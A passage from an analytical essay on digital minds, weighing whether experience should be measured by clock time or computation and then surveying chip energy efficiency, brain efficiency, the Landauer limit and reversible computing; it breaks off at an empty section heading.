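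That example refutes the claim that indistinguishable experiences are always equally bad, but it doesn't support measuring pain by clock time rather than computation. On the same hardware, two seconds of pain would take about twice as many computational steps as one second, so someone who measures pain by steps would also judge the longer pain worse.

Mogensen objects that the same-computation argument relies on the standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, which describes a sequence of states but not how long each one lasts. Experience takes place in time, so a model without time is probably incomplete, and its omission of speed is no evidence that speed is irrelevant to experience.

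Readers challenged this when Mogensen discussed the paper online. One asked him to imagine two physically identical brains, one of which goes through the same events twice as fast. The reader thought any plausible theory should imply that both have the same total pleasure, whether or not brains are computers. Mogensen replied that the same objection applies to any model that leaves out time. The reader then asked what such a model fails to explain about consciousness, and Mogensen answered that it fails to explain only that experience unfolds in time. Neither gave further reasons, and the disagreement was left unresolved.

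Another reader pointed out that raising a processor's clock speed shortens the pauses between steps but does not make signals travel faster within a step. If a mind experiences nothing during the pauses, removing them should not reduce its experience, just as shortening a dreamless sleep takes nothing from the day. This is a good point about modest changes to one chip, but it doesn't apply to a millionfold advantage over neurons, which would have to come mostly from faster components.

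*The subject in subjective time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends measuring experiences in subjective time but finds the usual argument for it inadequate. That argument, made by Schukraft among others, is that people already measure happiness and suffering subjectively and so should measure time that way too. The essay objects that this ignores the idea that time matters because it shows how much of an experience there is. Mogensen gives a different reply to the analogy. He accepts that when someone touches a hot stove, the duration of the burning sensation matters rather than the duration of the touch, but he points out that a clock can time both.

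Mogensen does not claim to have shown that clock time is the right measure. The working paper, *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen 2023), suggests that perhaps neither kind of duration matters, and that longer pains are worse because of some deeper property that usually accompanies length. On that basis, it questions whether the Simone case would support felt duration even if all her lives were equally good. The version published in *Noûs* (Mogensen 2025) accepts for the sake of argument that it would, and mainly argues that the lives are not equally good.

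Measuring experience by clock time also has an awkward consequence. Suppose an emulation has an hour-long headache and its operator runs it at a thousandth of human speed. The headache then lasts 42 days by the clock, so by this measure it is a thousand times as bad, although the emulation has the same thoughts and remembers the same hour. By the same reasoning, an operator could multiply a happy mind's welfare and save power by slowing it down. Lived seconds per joule would rise as minds got slower, until the energy used by memory outweighed the savings. One reader in the online discussion accepted a result of this kind, but it is at least as hard to believe as anything that follows from counting computation.

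For emulations, then, counting computation is the more plausible measure, though the case for it rests mainly on intuitions about examples like these.

### One fast mind or a thousand slow ones

If energy per operation is the same, one emulation running for a year at 1,000 times human speed uses about as much energy for computation as a thousand emulations running for a year at human speed.

| | One fast mind | A thousand minds at human speed |
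|---|---|---|
| Subjective years, in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clock years of experience, added across minds | 1 | 1,000 |
| Subjective years for each mind | 1,000 | 1 |
| Votes, at one per person | 1 | 1,000 |

If welfare is added up by subjective time and every subjective year is equally good, one mind running a thousand times faster has as much welfare as a thousand minds at ordinary speed. If it is added up by clock time, the thousand minds have a thousand times as much. Whether speed can substitute for numbers at all therefore depends on Premise 5.

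The two arrangements are very different for the individuals. The fast mind could spend centuries mastering a subject and live to see the results, but a friend at human speed who went away for a day would be gone for 2.7 years of the fast mind's life. Its last centuries might also be worse than its first. Each member of the other group gets at most a year, although that year may be one of many in an ordinary life.

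A mind's speed may affect the importance of its desires about the world less than the importance of its feelings. The reader who proposed the two identical brains suggested that a wish to marry, or a wish that others suffer less, doesn't become more important because the person thinks twice as fast. On theories that equate welfare with getting what one wants, a fast mind might gain little from its extra subjective years.

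Fairness also matters, because giving 1,000 years to one mind and none to anyone else is a very unequal use of resources, even if the total is the same. Fast minds could also have strong claims to be helped first in emergencies. Suppose a doctor is treating two patients in pain, a human and an AI running at 1,000 times human speed, and one must wait a minute longer than the other. That minute would be nearly 17 subjective hours for the AI, so by subjective time the AI has a much stronger claim to go first. The doctor might be able to avoid the choice by pausing the AI until its turn so that it feels no wait, though pausing someone without consent would raise other objections.

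The prison case has no single answer because a sentence has several purposes. If the court wants to impose a certain amount of hardship, it should count the years the prisoner experiences. If it wants to protect the public for four years, it has to count calendar years, but it could run the prisoner at human speed to avoid imposing 4,000 years of confinement.

### Whether a second run adds anything

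A thousand emulations could be exact copies that receive the same inputs and have the same thoughts in step. Bostrom's "Quantity of Experience" (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. One of his reasons is that a large enough universe would already contain every possible experience. If duplicates added nothing, preventing someone's agony here would not reduce the amount of suffering, because an exact duplicate of it would exist elsewhere.

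The same-computation argument implies that two runs of a program contain the same *kind* of experience, but it does not settle whether the second run adds anything to the first. Someone might infer that it adds nothing. To get a thousand years of welfare from a thousand identical runs, one must also count each run separately, as Bostrom does. The disagreement affects only exact duplicates, because copies that receive different inputs soon think different thoughts, and their experiences then count separately on either view.

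Counting the runs of a digital mind can be difficult. Bostrom considers computers with unreliable parts or partly duplicated circuits, and concludes that in some cases there could be a fractional number of identical experiences, such as one and a half. Some real computers do every calculation twice to catch errors. If an entire digital mind ran on such a machine, its owner would have to decide whether it was having each experience once or twice.

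### Minds that run only when someone calls them

A language model isn't copied from a brain, so there is no original brain to set its normal speed. Nobody has shown that language models have experiences, and even if one did, comparing its writing speed with a person's wouldn't show how much time it experienced.

The model also computes only when a request arrives. If a user takes a week to reply, no computation for that conversation takes place in the meantime, so the model doesn't spend the week waiting as a person would.

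If one service writes the same answer 20 times as fast as another, the clock-time view implies that any experience involved would last 20 times as long at the slower service. The computation view implies that the amount of experience would be equal if both services did the same computation, but they might not. Speculative decoding, for instance, can produce the same text in fewer serial steps. It is also unclear what to count when a model reads a prompt in parallel. Someone who counts total operations would attribute much more experience to the model than someone who counts serial steps, and human brains offer no comparison that would show which count is right.

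## How much more efficient ordinary chips can become

AI chips now sustain about 10^12 operations per joule, and at the central brain-equivalent they would need 5 × 10^13 to match a brain's energy efficiency. The energy per operation would have to fall from about 1,000 femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules) to 20.

### Where the energy goes

A digital chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage. To change a bit, the chip charges or discharges part of a transistor, which turns about ½CV² of energy into heat, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the part holds per volt. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that one of today's best transistors uses 0.03 to 0.05 fJ to switch on and off again. They estimate that multiplying two numbers and adding the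 result to a total uses 100 to 5,000 fJ, because transistors have to switch thousands of times.

Wires have capacitance too. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give about 2 picofarads per centimetre of wire, a figure that has hardly changed since 2007. At 0.7 volts, sending one bit one millimetre therefore takes about 50 femtojoules, as much as switching more than 2,000 transistors.

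Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older type would leak 520 watts, most of the power an H100 uses, but that the same number of newer fin-shaped ones would leak about a hundredth of a watt. They therefore leave leakage out of their estimate of the long-run limit.

Fetching data from memory can take far more energy than any of this. The table uses figures for 7-nanometre chips from *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026). The paper's memory figures are for 64-bit reads, so the table divides them by four to get the energy for reading one 16-bit number.

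| Step | Energy (fJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 16-bit numbers | 110 |
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 210 |
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 1,310 |
| Read a 16-bit number from a small memory on the chip | 1,900 |
| Read it from high-bandwidth memory beside the chip | 88,000 |
| Read it from ordinary computer memory | 325,000 |

Newer high-bandwidth memory uses 3,440 fJ per bit, according to *RPU* (2026), a design study for a chip that runs reasoning models. That is 55,000 fJ for a 16-bit number, still about 170 times the energy needed to multiply and add it.

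*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives the example of a language model with 7 billion parameters. Fetching them all from laptop-style memory takes 2.24 joules per token. Using the table's figures for energy per operation, the arithmetic takes only 0.002 joules. A mind that did 10^15 FLOP/s and fetched a fresh 16-bit number for every multiplication would draw about 160 watts for arithmetic and 27,500 watts for fetching the numbers, even with the newer memory.

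Chips save most of this energy by using each number many times before discarding it, as they do when they serve many users in one batch. Differences in reuse may explain why two experts disagreed at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025). Vivienne Sze of MIT said that moving data uses much more of AI's energy than computing does, which fits a chip that uses each number once. William Dally of Nvidia said that, thanks to better communication, computing now uses most of the energy, which fits a chip that uses each number hundreds of times.

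### Why shrinking transistors stopped being enough

Until about 2005, engineers made chips more efficient mainly by making transistors smaller. If they cut every dimension by 30%, capacitance fell by 30%, and they could lower the voltage by 30% as well. Switching energy then fell to 0.7 × 0.7², or 34% of what it had been, so each generation of chips got nearly three times as many switches from a joule.

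Voltages stopped falling because a transistor never switches off completely. At room temperature, lowering its control voltage by 60 millivolts cuts the current tenfold at best. A transistor designed to turn on at a lower voltage therefore leaks much more current when it is off. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that a practical chip needs 0.2 volts to limit leakage and another 0.3 volts to deliver enough current. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, so going down to 0.5 would only halve the switching energy. In theory a transistor can work at 36 millivolts, but it would then pass just four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings.

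With the voltage fixed, a 30% shrink saves only 30% of the switching energy, and even less on wires and memory. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for generating text, reports that between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations, energy use fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 for arithmetic, 1.3 to 2.4 for small on-chip memories, and less than 2 for wires.

### The recent trend

AI chips have kept improving anyway. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, says that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, doubling about every 2.7 years. Those figures don't match, because 40% annual growth doubles efficiency in 2.1 years. Epoch AI's earlier *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which fits the 40% rate. But Epoch AI also says that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does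 three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of only 32% a year.

At 40% a year, the fiftyfold improvement from 10^12 to 5 × 10^13 operations per joule would take just under 12 years. If efficiency doubles only every 2.7 years, it would take 15. Chips would then match the brain's efficiency between 2038 and 2041, if 10^15 FLOP/s is the right figure for a brain. If 10^13 is enough, chips are already more efficient, and if the right figure is 10^17, matching the brain would take about 25 years at the faster rate. Matching the power use of a whole human body would take about nine years at 40% a year, since the central machine uses about 1,900 watts with its overheads and a body uses 100.

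The trend may not last that long, because much of the gain came from using shorter numbers. Dally estimated that AI hardware became 1,250 times as efficient between 2012 and 2024. He attributed the gains to number formats, more complex instructions and skipping zeros rather than smaller transistors. The shortest format went from 32 bits to 4 in that time. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, each halving roughly doubles a chip's throughput, so three halvings would account for a factor of about 8. The factor could be as high as 64 for multiplication alone, because the number of logic gates in a multiplier grows with the square of the format's length in bits.

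Nvidia's 4-bit format covers the range from −6 to 6, and each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor that adjusts the range to fit them. Each number has only 16 possible values, which leaves very little room for smaller formats. Dally called the gains from number formats and complex instructions "largely mined out", and Epoch AI sees little or no room below 4 bits. Training can still gain a little from smaller formats. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* projects that 8-bit training could be standard by around 2028, and reports that 4-bit training still has stability problems.

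### A ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how far conventional chips can go before physics stops them. They added up the energy for switching transistors and for charging wires:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × wire length × capacitance per metre × V²)

They then chose a plausible range for the best value each quantity could ever reach. A very simple circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time, so they allowed between 30 and 3,000 switches per operation. They assumed that each switch uses between 0.00003 and 0.001 fJ and charges at least one wire between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, at a voltage between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw.

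The central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so values from about 10^15 to 2.4 × 10^16 are quite likely. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16 bits. That was 207 times the H100's rated efficiency in 2023. Nvidia rates its 2026 chip, the R200, at 2.5 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, so the central 4-bit estimate is about 190 times higher. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach that estimate in roughly 16 years.

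Some of the inputs are optimistic. Even the highest switching energy in the range is only about a thirtieth of what Mamaluy and colleagues calculate for the best current transistors. The estimate also leaves out the energy needed to move data over the long distance to and from memory, so it is an upper limit on rated peak efficiency, and real workloads would fall short of it. If they reached half of that limit, as well-run clusters do now, a digital mind at the central brain-equivalent would draw about 7 watts with 16-bit numbers, a third of what a brain uses, and less than half a watt with 4-bit numbers. Shulman and Bostrom's example gives each digital mind 0.8 watts on the food-only budget, which conventional chips could meet only if a mind can run on numbers only a few bits long.

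Mamaluy and colleagues describe an American Energy Department roadmap that aims to make microelectronics 100 times as efficient within ten years and 1,000 times within twenty. The first goal requires efficiency to improve by 58% a year, which is faster than the trend. The second would take AI chips well past Ho and colleagues' central estimate, so it probably requires another kind of hardware.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

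In 2022 Jacob Cannell, a software engineer who writes about AI, argued that machines can't be much more energy-efficient than the brain. His claim applies to irreversible computing, which turns the energy of each signal into heat. Brains and ordinary chips both work this way. The argument has four main steps.

1. A reliable signal needs about 10^-19 joules for each nanometre of wire it crosses. Cannell got this by dividing the wire into pieces about as wide as an electron's wavelength and charging each piece the energy of one reliable bit.
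2. The brain contains about a billion metres of nerve fibre. If each carries 10 bits a second, signalling needs at least 1 watt, or about 0.1 with weaker signals and error correction.
3. Synapses do between 10^14 and 10^15 multiplications a second. To get 8-bit accuracy from an analog signal, each multiplication needs about 100,000 charged particles and 10^-15 joules, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watts.
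4. The brain runs on between 10 and 20 watts, so it uses only about ten times the minimum for a machine of its size doing the same operations.

Cannell thought current chips were also within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limits but wasted energy by storing a network's weights far from the circuits that use them. Moving 10^15 bits of weights across 3 centimetres a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts by his formula. In a brain, the weights stay at the synapses and only the neurons' outputs travel, which is about 10,000 times less data. He expected engineers to copy this layout eventually and reach about 10 watts per mind.

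Cannell's treatment of wires drew the most criticism. One reader objected that electrons in a metal behave as waves and can flow past a regular lattice of atoms, so a wire need not lose a fixed amount of energy per nanometre. Another pointed to Ethernet cable, which carries 10 billion bits a second in each direction over 100 metres of copper. The equipment uses 2 to 5 watts at each end, while Cannell's formula for reliable signals implies that the cable alone should need about 200 watts.

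Cannell replied that his model predicts almost exactly the capacitance that physicists calculate for a simple wire, which he thought could not be a coincidence. At 1 volt, the figure from Ho and colleagues gives 10^-19 joules per nanometre, so his formula summarises ordinary chip wires well. It works less well as a limit, because the energy to charge a wire falls with the square of the voltage. At 0.1 volts that energy is a hundred times lower than at 1 volt, while Cannell's minimum is only ten times lower. A long cable uses even less energy for its length because it sends each bit as a travelling pulse and doesn't charge the whole cable.

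The figure for synapses depends heavily on their accuracy. Each extra bit of analog accuracy takes four times as many particles, so a 5-bit synapse would need only 1/64 of the energy of an 8-bit one. Cannell cites measurements of around 5 bits, though he thinks the most accurate synapses dominate the total. Still, his figure of 10^-15 joules is close to Ho and colleagues' ceiling of about 0.9 × 10^-15 joules for an 8-bit operation. Since the two estimates used different methods, it seems reasonable to expect that irreversible hardware can improve on the brain's 20 fJ per operation by roughly a factor of 20, if the central brain-equivalent is right.

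All of this concerns the energy needed to do the brain's operations. One reader commented that Cannell had in effect shown that the brain is efficient at being itself. Sandberg's sorting example suggests that an AI built from scratch may need far fewer operations than a brain, so Cannell's argument is much stronger for brain emulations than for AIs built from scratch.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, also thought the treatment of wires seemed wrong, but he didn't think much depended on it. If a machine as able as a person used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, he wrote, its electricity would still cost well below his local minimum wage. The machine would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Ho and colleagues use for American industry. They also calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth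 of the chip's price in 2023. Byrnes expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of power for them. Cannell largely agreed, but noted that efficiency matters a great deal for robots, which have to carry their power supply.

Byrnes is right about the cost of hiring a digital worker, but his reply doesn't support the claim that digital minds get more life from each joule than humans do. A 20-kilowatt mind running at human speed uses as much power as 200 human bodies.

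### Hardware that keeps data close

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by storing weights beside the circuits that use them and sending signals only when an artificial neuron fires. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that most of these chips use the same digital transistors as ordinary chips, so they have the same physical limits. They save energy by moving less data and not running idle parts, which saves a lot when few neurons are active but very little when most are. They also do less work per second than graphics processors, which remain the better choice for training large models. At the National Academies workshop, Tamar Eilam of IBM described a brain-inspired prototype as extremely energy-efficient but said it could run only smaller models.

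Other designers put the arithmetic inside the memory chips. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) compares an operation that takes 3,010 picojoules on a conventional server, nearly all of it for moving data, with 170 picojoules when the arithmetic happens in memory. The total falls 18-fold even though the arithmetic alone takes twice as much energy as before. Reading the data still takes a lot of energy. In *Sangam* (2025), a design of this kind for language models, computing and communication take only about 5–20% of the energy, and opening and reading the memory cells takes the rest. These are design estimates, and a finished system would also use energy for cooling and while idle.

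A chip can also keep the whole model in on-chip memory, as Cerebras's wafers do. Reading a byte there takes about a hundredth of the energy of reading it from separate memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). But on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so an emulation would need about 1,300 wafers to store even the low estimate of 59 terabytes for a brain's synapses. As a compromise, the *RPU* study proposes a small memory module that uses 1,450 fJ per bit instead of 3,440. It holds 1/192 as much as a standard module, and each gigabyte costs 1.8 times as much.

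Analog chips multiply by letting currents or charges add up, so a few movements of charge replace thousands of switches. Mamaluy and colleagues think such circuits could reduce the energy per operation to 1–100 fJ, which includes the 20 fJ needed to match a brain. So far this estimate applies to individual devices, and manufacturers would have to redesign their transistors for accuracy and low leakage. Analog chips are also less exact than digital ones, and small errors may build up in a long calculation.

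The most specialised chips, such as Taalas's, have one model built in. If the company's figures are right, its chip performs about 10^11 operations per joule when generating text for a single user. That is a tenth of what ordinary chips sustain on work that keeps them busy, and slightly more than 1/500 of the central figure for the brain. Sze warned against hard-coding models because their weights and structures differ so much, and every new model would need a new chip.

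## What thermodynamics allows

The most efficient conventional chip that Ho and colleagues consider plausible would use about 3.4 × 10^-15 joules for a 16-bit operation. Thermodynamics sets a minimum about a million times lower for erasing one bit of information. A computer that never erased information could in principle avoid this minimum.

### Why erasing a bit makes heat

A box with a microscopic bead inside can serve as a one-bit memory. A low wall divides the box in two, and the bead stands for 0 when on the left and 1 when on the right. Erasing the bit means putting the bead on the left, whichever side it started on. This reduces the number of possible states from two to one.

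Under the laws of motion, two different situations can't turn into exactly the same one. The information about which side the bead started on must therefore still exist, and since it has left the box, it must be in the motion of the surrounding atoms. A system with W equally likely arrangements has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The box goes from two possible arrangements to one, so its entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero, and the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.

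Adding entropy to the surroundings takes energy, and temperature is the exchange rate between the two. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel says that the result follows almost trivially from this definition of temperature:

minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

The Landauer limit, which Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, it is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses this figure as a benchmark for learning machines.

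The formula assumes that 0 and 1 are equally likely. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert gives the more general rule that the minimum is kT times the drop in entropy. If a bit is 0 in 95% of cases, erasing it removes less uncertainty, and the minimum falls to 29% of the usual figure.

Experiments have confirmed the limit. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues used a laser to hold a tiny glass bead in water, in a trap with two hollows. They erased a bit by pushing the bead into one hollow, and used its movements to calculate the heat released. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the average heat came to kT ln 2. In 2014 Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer made a more precise measurement with a particle whose position they controlled electrically. They found a limit of 0.71 ± 0.03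 kT for slow erasure, which agrees with the predicted 0.69 kT.

Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* objects that the simple formula applies only to an erasure that fails half the time or takes forever, because a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier between its two states. For the chance of an accidental jump to be one in 10^15, the barrier must be about 35 kT high, or 50 times the Landauer limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to his essay, questions whether reliable erasure has to use that much more energy. In principle it doesn't, because a machine can recover the energy it uses to raise the barrier when it lowers the barrier again. Ordinary chips don't recover this energy, so Cannell's figure is a reasonable guide to machines like them. He is also right that fast erasure releases extra heat.

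At body temperature, a brain's 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, and Carlsmith's ceiling is based on this number. A cold room wouldn't raise it because, as Riedel told Open Philanthropy, the relevant temperature is that of the blood and skull, through which the brain has to get rid of its entropy.

### Why erased bits do not convert into FLOP

Suppose a machine adds two 16-bit numbers, keeps a 16-bit sum and discards both inputs. It started with 32 bits and has 16 left, so it has erased 16, which must release at least 4.6 × 10^-20 joules of heat. If it keeps one input along with the sum, subtraction can recover the other input, so the machine erases nothing and the addition has no minimum heat release.

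Real chips erase many more bits during a calculation, because each of the small circuits that make up an adder discards its inputs. They also use far more energy than those erasures require. The 7-nanometre adder that Lemieux and Overton describe uses 110 femtojoules, about 2.4 million times the minimum for erasing 16 bits.

The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that computers generally erase on the order of one bit per operation. He thought reproducing what a brain does was very unlikely to take many FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Riedel agreed and gave the example of a rock flying at someone's head. Trillions of photons carry information to the eye about the rock's path, but the brain needs only to decide whether to dodge left or right, so it has to discard nearly all of that information.

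The table gives the minimum power for a machine that does 10^15 FLOP/s at 300 kelvin.

| Bits erased per FLOP | Minimum power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 microwatts |
| 16 | 46 microwatts |
| 1,000 | 3 milliwatts |
| 1,000,000 | 3 watts |

Even at 1,000 erased bits per FLOP, the thermodynamic minimum power is about a 7,000th of what a brain uses. Premise 6 of the argument, that physics allows computers far more efficient than today's, therefore holds at the central estimate of brain-equivalent computation. Whether anyone can build such computers is much less certain.

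### How close the brain comes to the limit

Levy and Calvert found that a neuron uses about 10^8 times as much energy per bit of computation as the Landauer limit allows. In *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) estimated that charging a neuron's membrane from its resting voltage to its firing threshold takes about 2.7 × 10^-13 joules. If each spike carries 6 bits, that is 4.5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, over 15 million times the limit. They added that this energy estimate was about a hundred times too low because it ignored leakage and inhibitory signals.

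Measurements in flies give a similar number. *Brain activity and cognition*, a review of thermodynamics and the brain, cites findings that a blowfly's visual system uses around 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit.

In their 2025 preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo reached a very different answer. They calculated that the 3 watts they attribute to computing and communication in the human brain is only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. They estimated the limit by modelling groups of neurons that store information in repeating patterns of spikes.

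1. A human brain can store 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, or about 6 × 10^19 bits.
2. It works through this whole store every 50 milliseconds. Each FLOP takes up three 64-bit numbers, two inputs and one output, so the brain does 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
3. Each FLOP erases its two inputs, or 128 bits.
4. At body temperature, erasing that many bits takes at least 2.37 watts.

The high result depends on the size of the store and the rate at which the brain works through it. Using 64-bit numbers, known as double precision, doesn't affect it. With 32-bit numbers, the same store would give twice as many FLOP per second, but each would erase half as many bits, so the total would be the same.

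Ma and Guo reached such a large store by assuming that neurons can distinguish spike times as little as 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds apart. This is the Planck time, far shorter than any interval anyone has measured. They also arranged the neurons in nested groups, which multiplies the number of possible patterns. Their store is about 140,000 bits per synapse, whereas Olin-Ammentorp assumed 4.7. If each synapse receives one spike per second, the brain would have to erase nearly two million bits for every spike that arrives.

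Their conservative estimate of the store, without the nesting, is about 900 times smaller. The same calculation then gives a limit of 2.6 milliwatts, so the brain would use over 1,100 times the minimum, even with spike times accurate to the Planck time. The published version, Ma and Guo (2026), *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, keeps the ratio of 1.26 but calls the limit "merely a rough reference". Ma and Guo also treat the ratio as support for their estimate of the brain's capacity, but the support is weak because a brain that erased a billion times fewer bits would also obey the laws of physics.

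One part of a neuron may operate near the limit. Levy and colleagues assumed that about 5,000 incoming signals together raise a neuron's voltage by 16 millivolts, so each adds about 3.2 microvolts. Random thermal motion makes the voltage fluctuate by about 3.8 microvolts, so the average signal is about as small as it could be without disappearing into the noise. But a neuron uses most of its energy to carry those signals to the place where it adds them up.

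Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that ribosomes, which make proteins, use only about a hundred times the minimum energy for their computation. He expected neurons to be much less efficient, since a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along a fibre. A gap of around 10^8 is therefore far more credible than one of 1.26, and it leaves machines plenty of room to be more efficient than brains.

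### Computing without erasing

Most logic gates, the basic circuits in a computer, lose information. An AND gate has two inputs and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If its output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs. A reversible gate avoids this loss by giving a different output for each combination of inputs. The Toffoli gate, for instance, has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate a second time restores the original inputs.

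Replacing the gates is not enough, because the computer soon fills up with intermediate results, and erasing them dissipates at least the Landauer minimum of energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed how to clear them in any computation without this minimum loss.

1. Run the program with reversible gates, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Copy the final answer into blank memory.
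3. Run the program backwards, which undoes each intermediate result in turn and leaves the computer as it was at the start, apart from the copied answer.

The method takes about twice as many steps as the ordinary program and needs enough memory for all the intermediate results. In 1989 Bennett reduced the memory by dividing the program into segments and saving a checkpoint after some of them. The computer can undo old checkpoints to make room for new ones, but then has to repeat some of the work. The table shows his scheme applied to a program of 1,024 segments.

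| Checkpoints in memory at once | Segments run, forwards or backwards | Time compared with the ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2,047 | 2 times |
| 63 | 3,969 | 3.9 times |
| 11 | 59,049 | 58 times |

Riedel estimated the slowdown at a factor of two or three. That is realistic if memory is plentiful, but each checkpoint of a brain emulation might take many terabytes.

Wolpert doesn't think reversible computing gets around the Landauer limit for a reusable machine. He argues that reusing the machine would require erasing everything stored along the way, as well as the old input, which would cancel the savings. Bennett's third step avoids the first problem by removing the intermediate results without erasing them. Wolpert is right that the old input would have to be erased, and the copied answer takes up memory too. Takahashi and Hayashi similarly argue that reversible computing can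 seem to provide knowledge for no energy if the machine keeps receiving blank memory and the energy used to prepare that memory isn't counted.

For a mind, these remaining erasures would take very little energy. Even if it took in a billion bits per second through its senses and eventually erased them all, doing so at the Landauer limit would take about 3 trillionths of a watt. Riedel likewise notes that in computing generally, the intermediate results are usually far larger than the inputs and outputs.

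Bennett's method would run each stretch of an emulation's thought once forwards and at least once in reverse. Nobody knows whether the reverse run would involve any experience. If it did, the emulation might feel the same pain more than once.

### Circuits that give energy back

A computer that erases nothing can still waste energy. Kaplan compared this to a zipper, which can open and close but produces heat in both directions. To save energy, a reversible computer also needs circuits that lose little energy as they operate.

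An ordinary chip connects a wire directly to the power supply, and about ½CV² turns into heat as charge rushes in. If the supply instead raises its voltage gradually over a time t, less energy turns into heat:

energy lost ≈ (RC ÷ t) × CV²

R is the circuit's resistance, C is its capacitance, and the charging time t has to be much longer than RC. When the supply lowers its voltage again, the charge flows back and the supply recovers most of the energy. Engineers call such circuits adiabatic. For example, a circuit with a resistance of 10,000 ohms and a capacitance of one femtofarad has an RC of 10 picoseconds. Charging it over one nanosecond loses 2% as much energy as charging it suddenly, and charging it over ten nanoseconds loses 0.2% as much.

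The energy lost per operation is therefore proportional to the circuit's speed. The circuit needs reversible logic because it can't return its charge in a controlled way once it has discarded its inputs. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that switching to reversible logic isn't worthwhile while chips lose thousands of kT per operation in other ways, because the Landauer minimum is then a tiny part of the total loss. Adiabatic circuits reduce those other losses too, so the switch could become worthwhile well before chips reach the Landauer limit.

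Stiefel and Coggan doubted that reversible computing could work at the speeds that conventional processors need, let alone those a superintelligent AI would need. Energy losses do increase with speed, but a mind that thinks at human speed could run on much slower circuits. At that speed, a simulation that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds has 100,000 nanoseconds to compute each step. If ordinary circuits could compute a step in 1,000 nanoseconds, adiabatic ones could run 100 times more slowly and still finish in time.

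### Why the cheapest mind is a slow one

On ordinary hardware, an hour of a mind's life takes about the same energy at any speed. Adiabatic hardware breaks this rule. Doubling the speed doubles the number of operations per second and also doubles the energy lost in each one, so power rises fourfold:

power = p × s²

energy per lived second = p × s

Here s is the mind's speed relative to a human's, and p is the power it uses at human speed. Suppose p is 10 watts, an invented figure, and the operator has 1,000 watts available.

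| Speed | Power per mind | Number of minds | Total years lived per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 watts | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 watts | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 watts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 watts | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

On this kind of hardware, with a fixed power supply, slowing every mind tenfold increases the total thinking tenfold but takes 100 times as many machines. The operator must therefore choose between faster minds and more total thought, whereas people who argue for digital minds usually claim both advantages at once.

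Slowing down doesn't help forever, because transistors leak current even when they do nothing. If each machine leaks 0.1 watts, the energy per lived second becomes:

energy per lived second = 0.1 ÷ s + 10 × s

A digital mind uses the least energy per second of experience at a tenth of human speed, when each such second takes 2 joules. At human speed it takes 10.1 joules. It takes the same amount at a hundredth of human speed, because the hardware leaks energy for 100 seconds to produce one second of experience. The cost of hardware also favours faster minds, since a slow mind occupies its machine for many calendar years per year of experience.

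### Reversible chips so far

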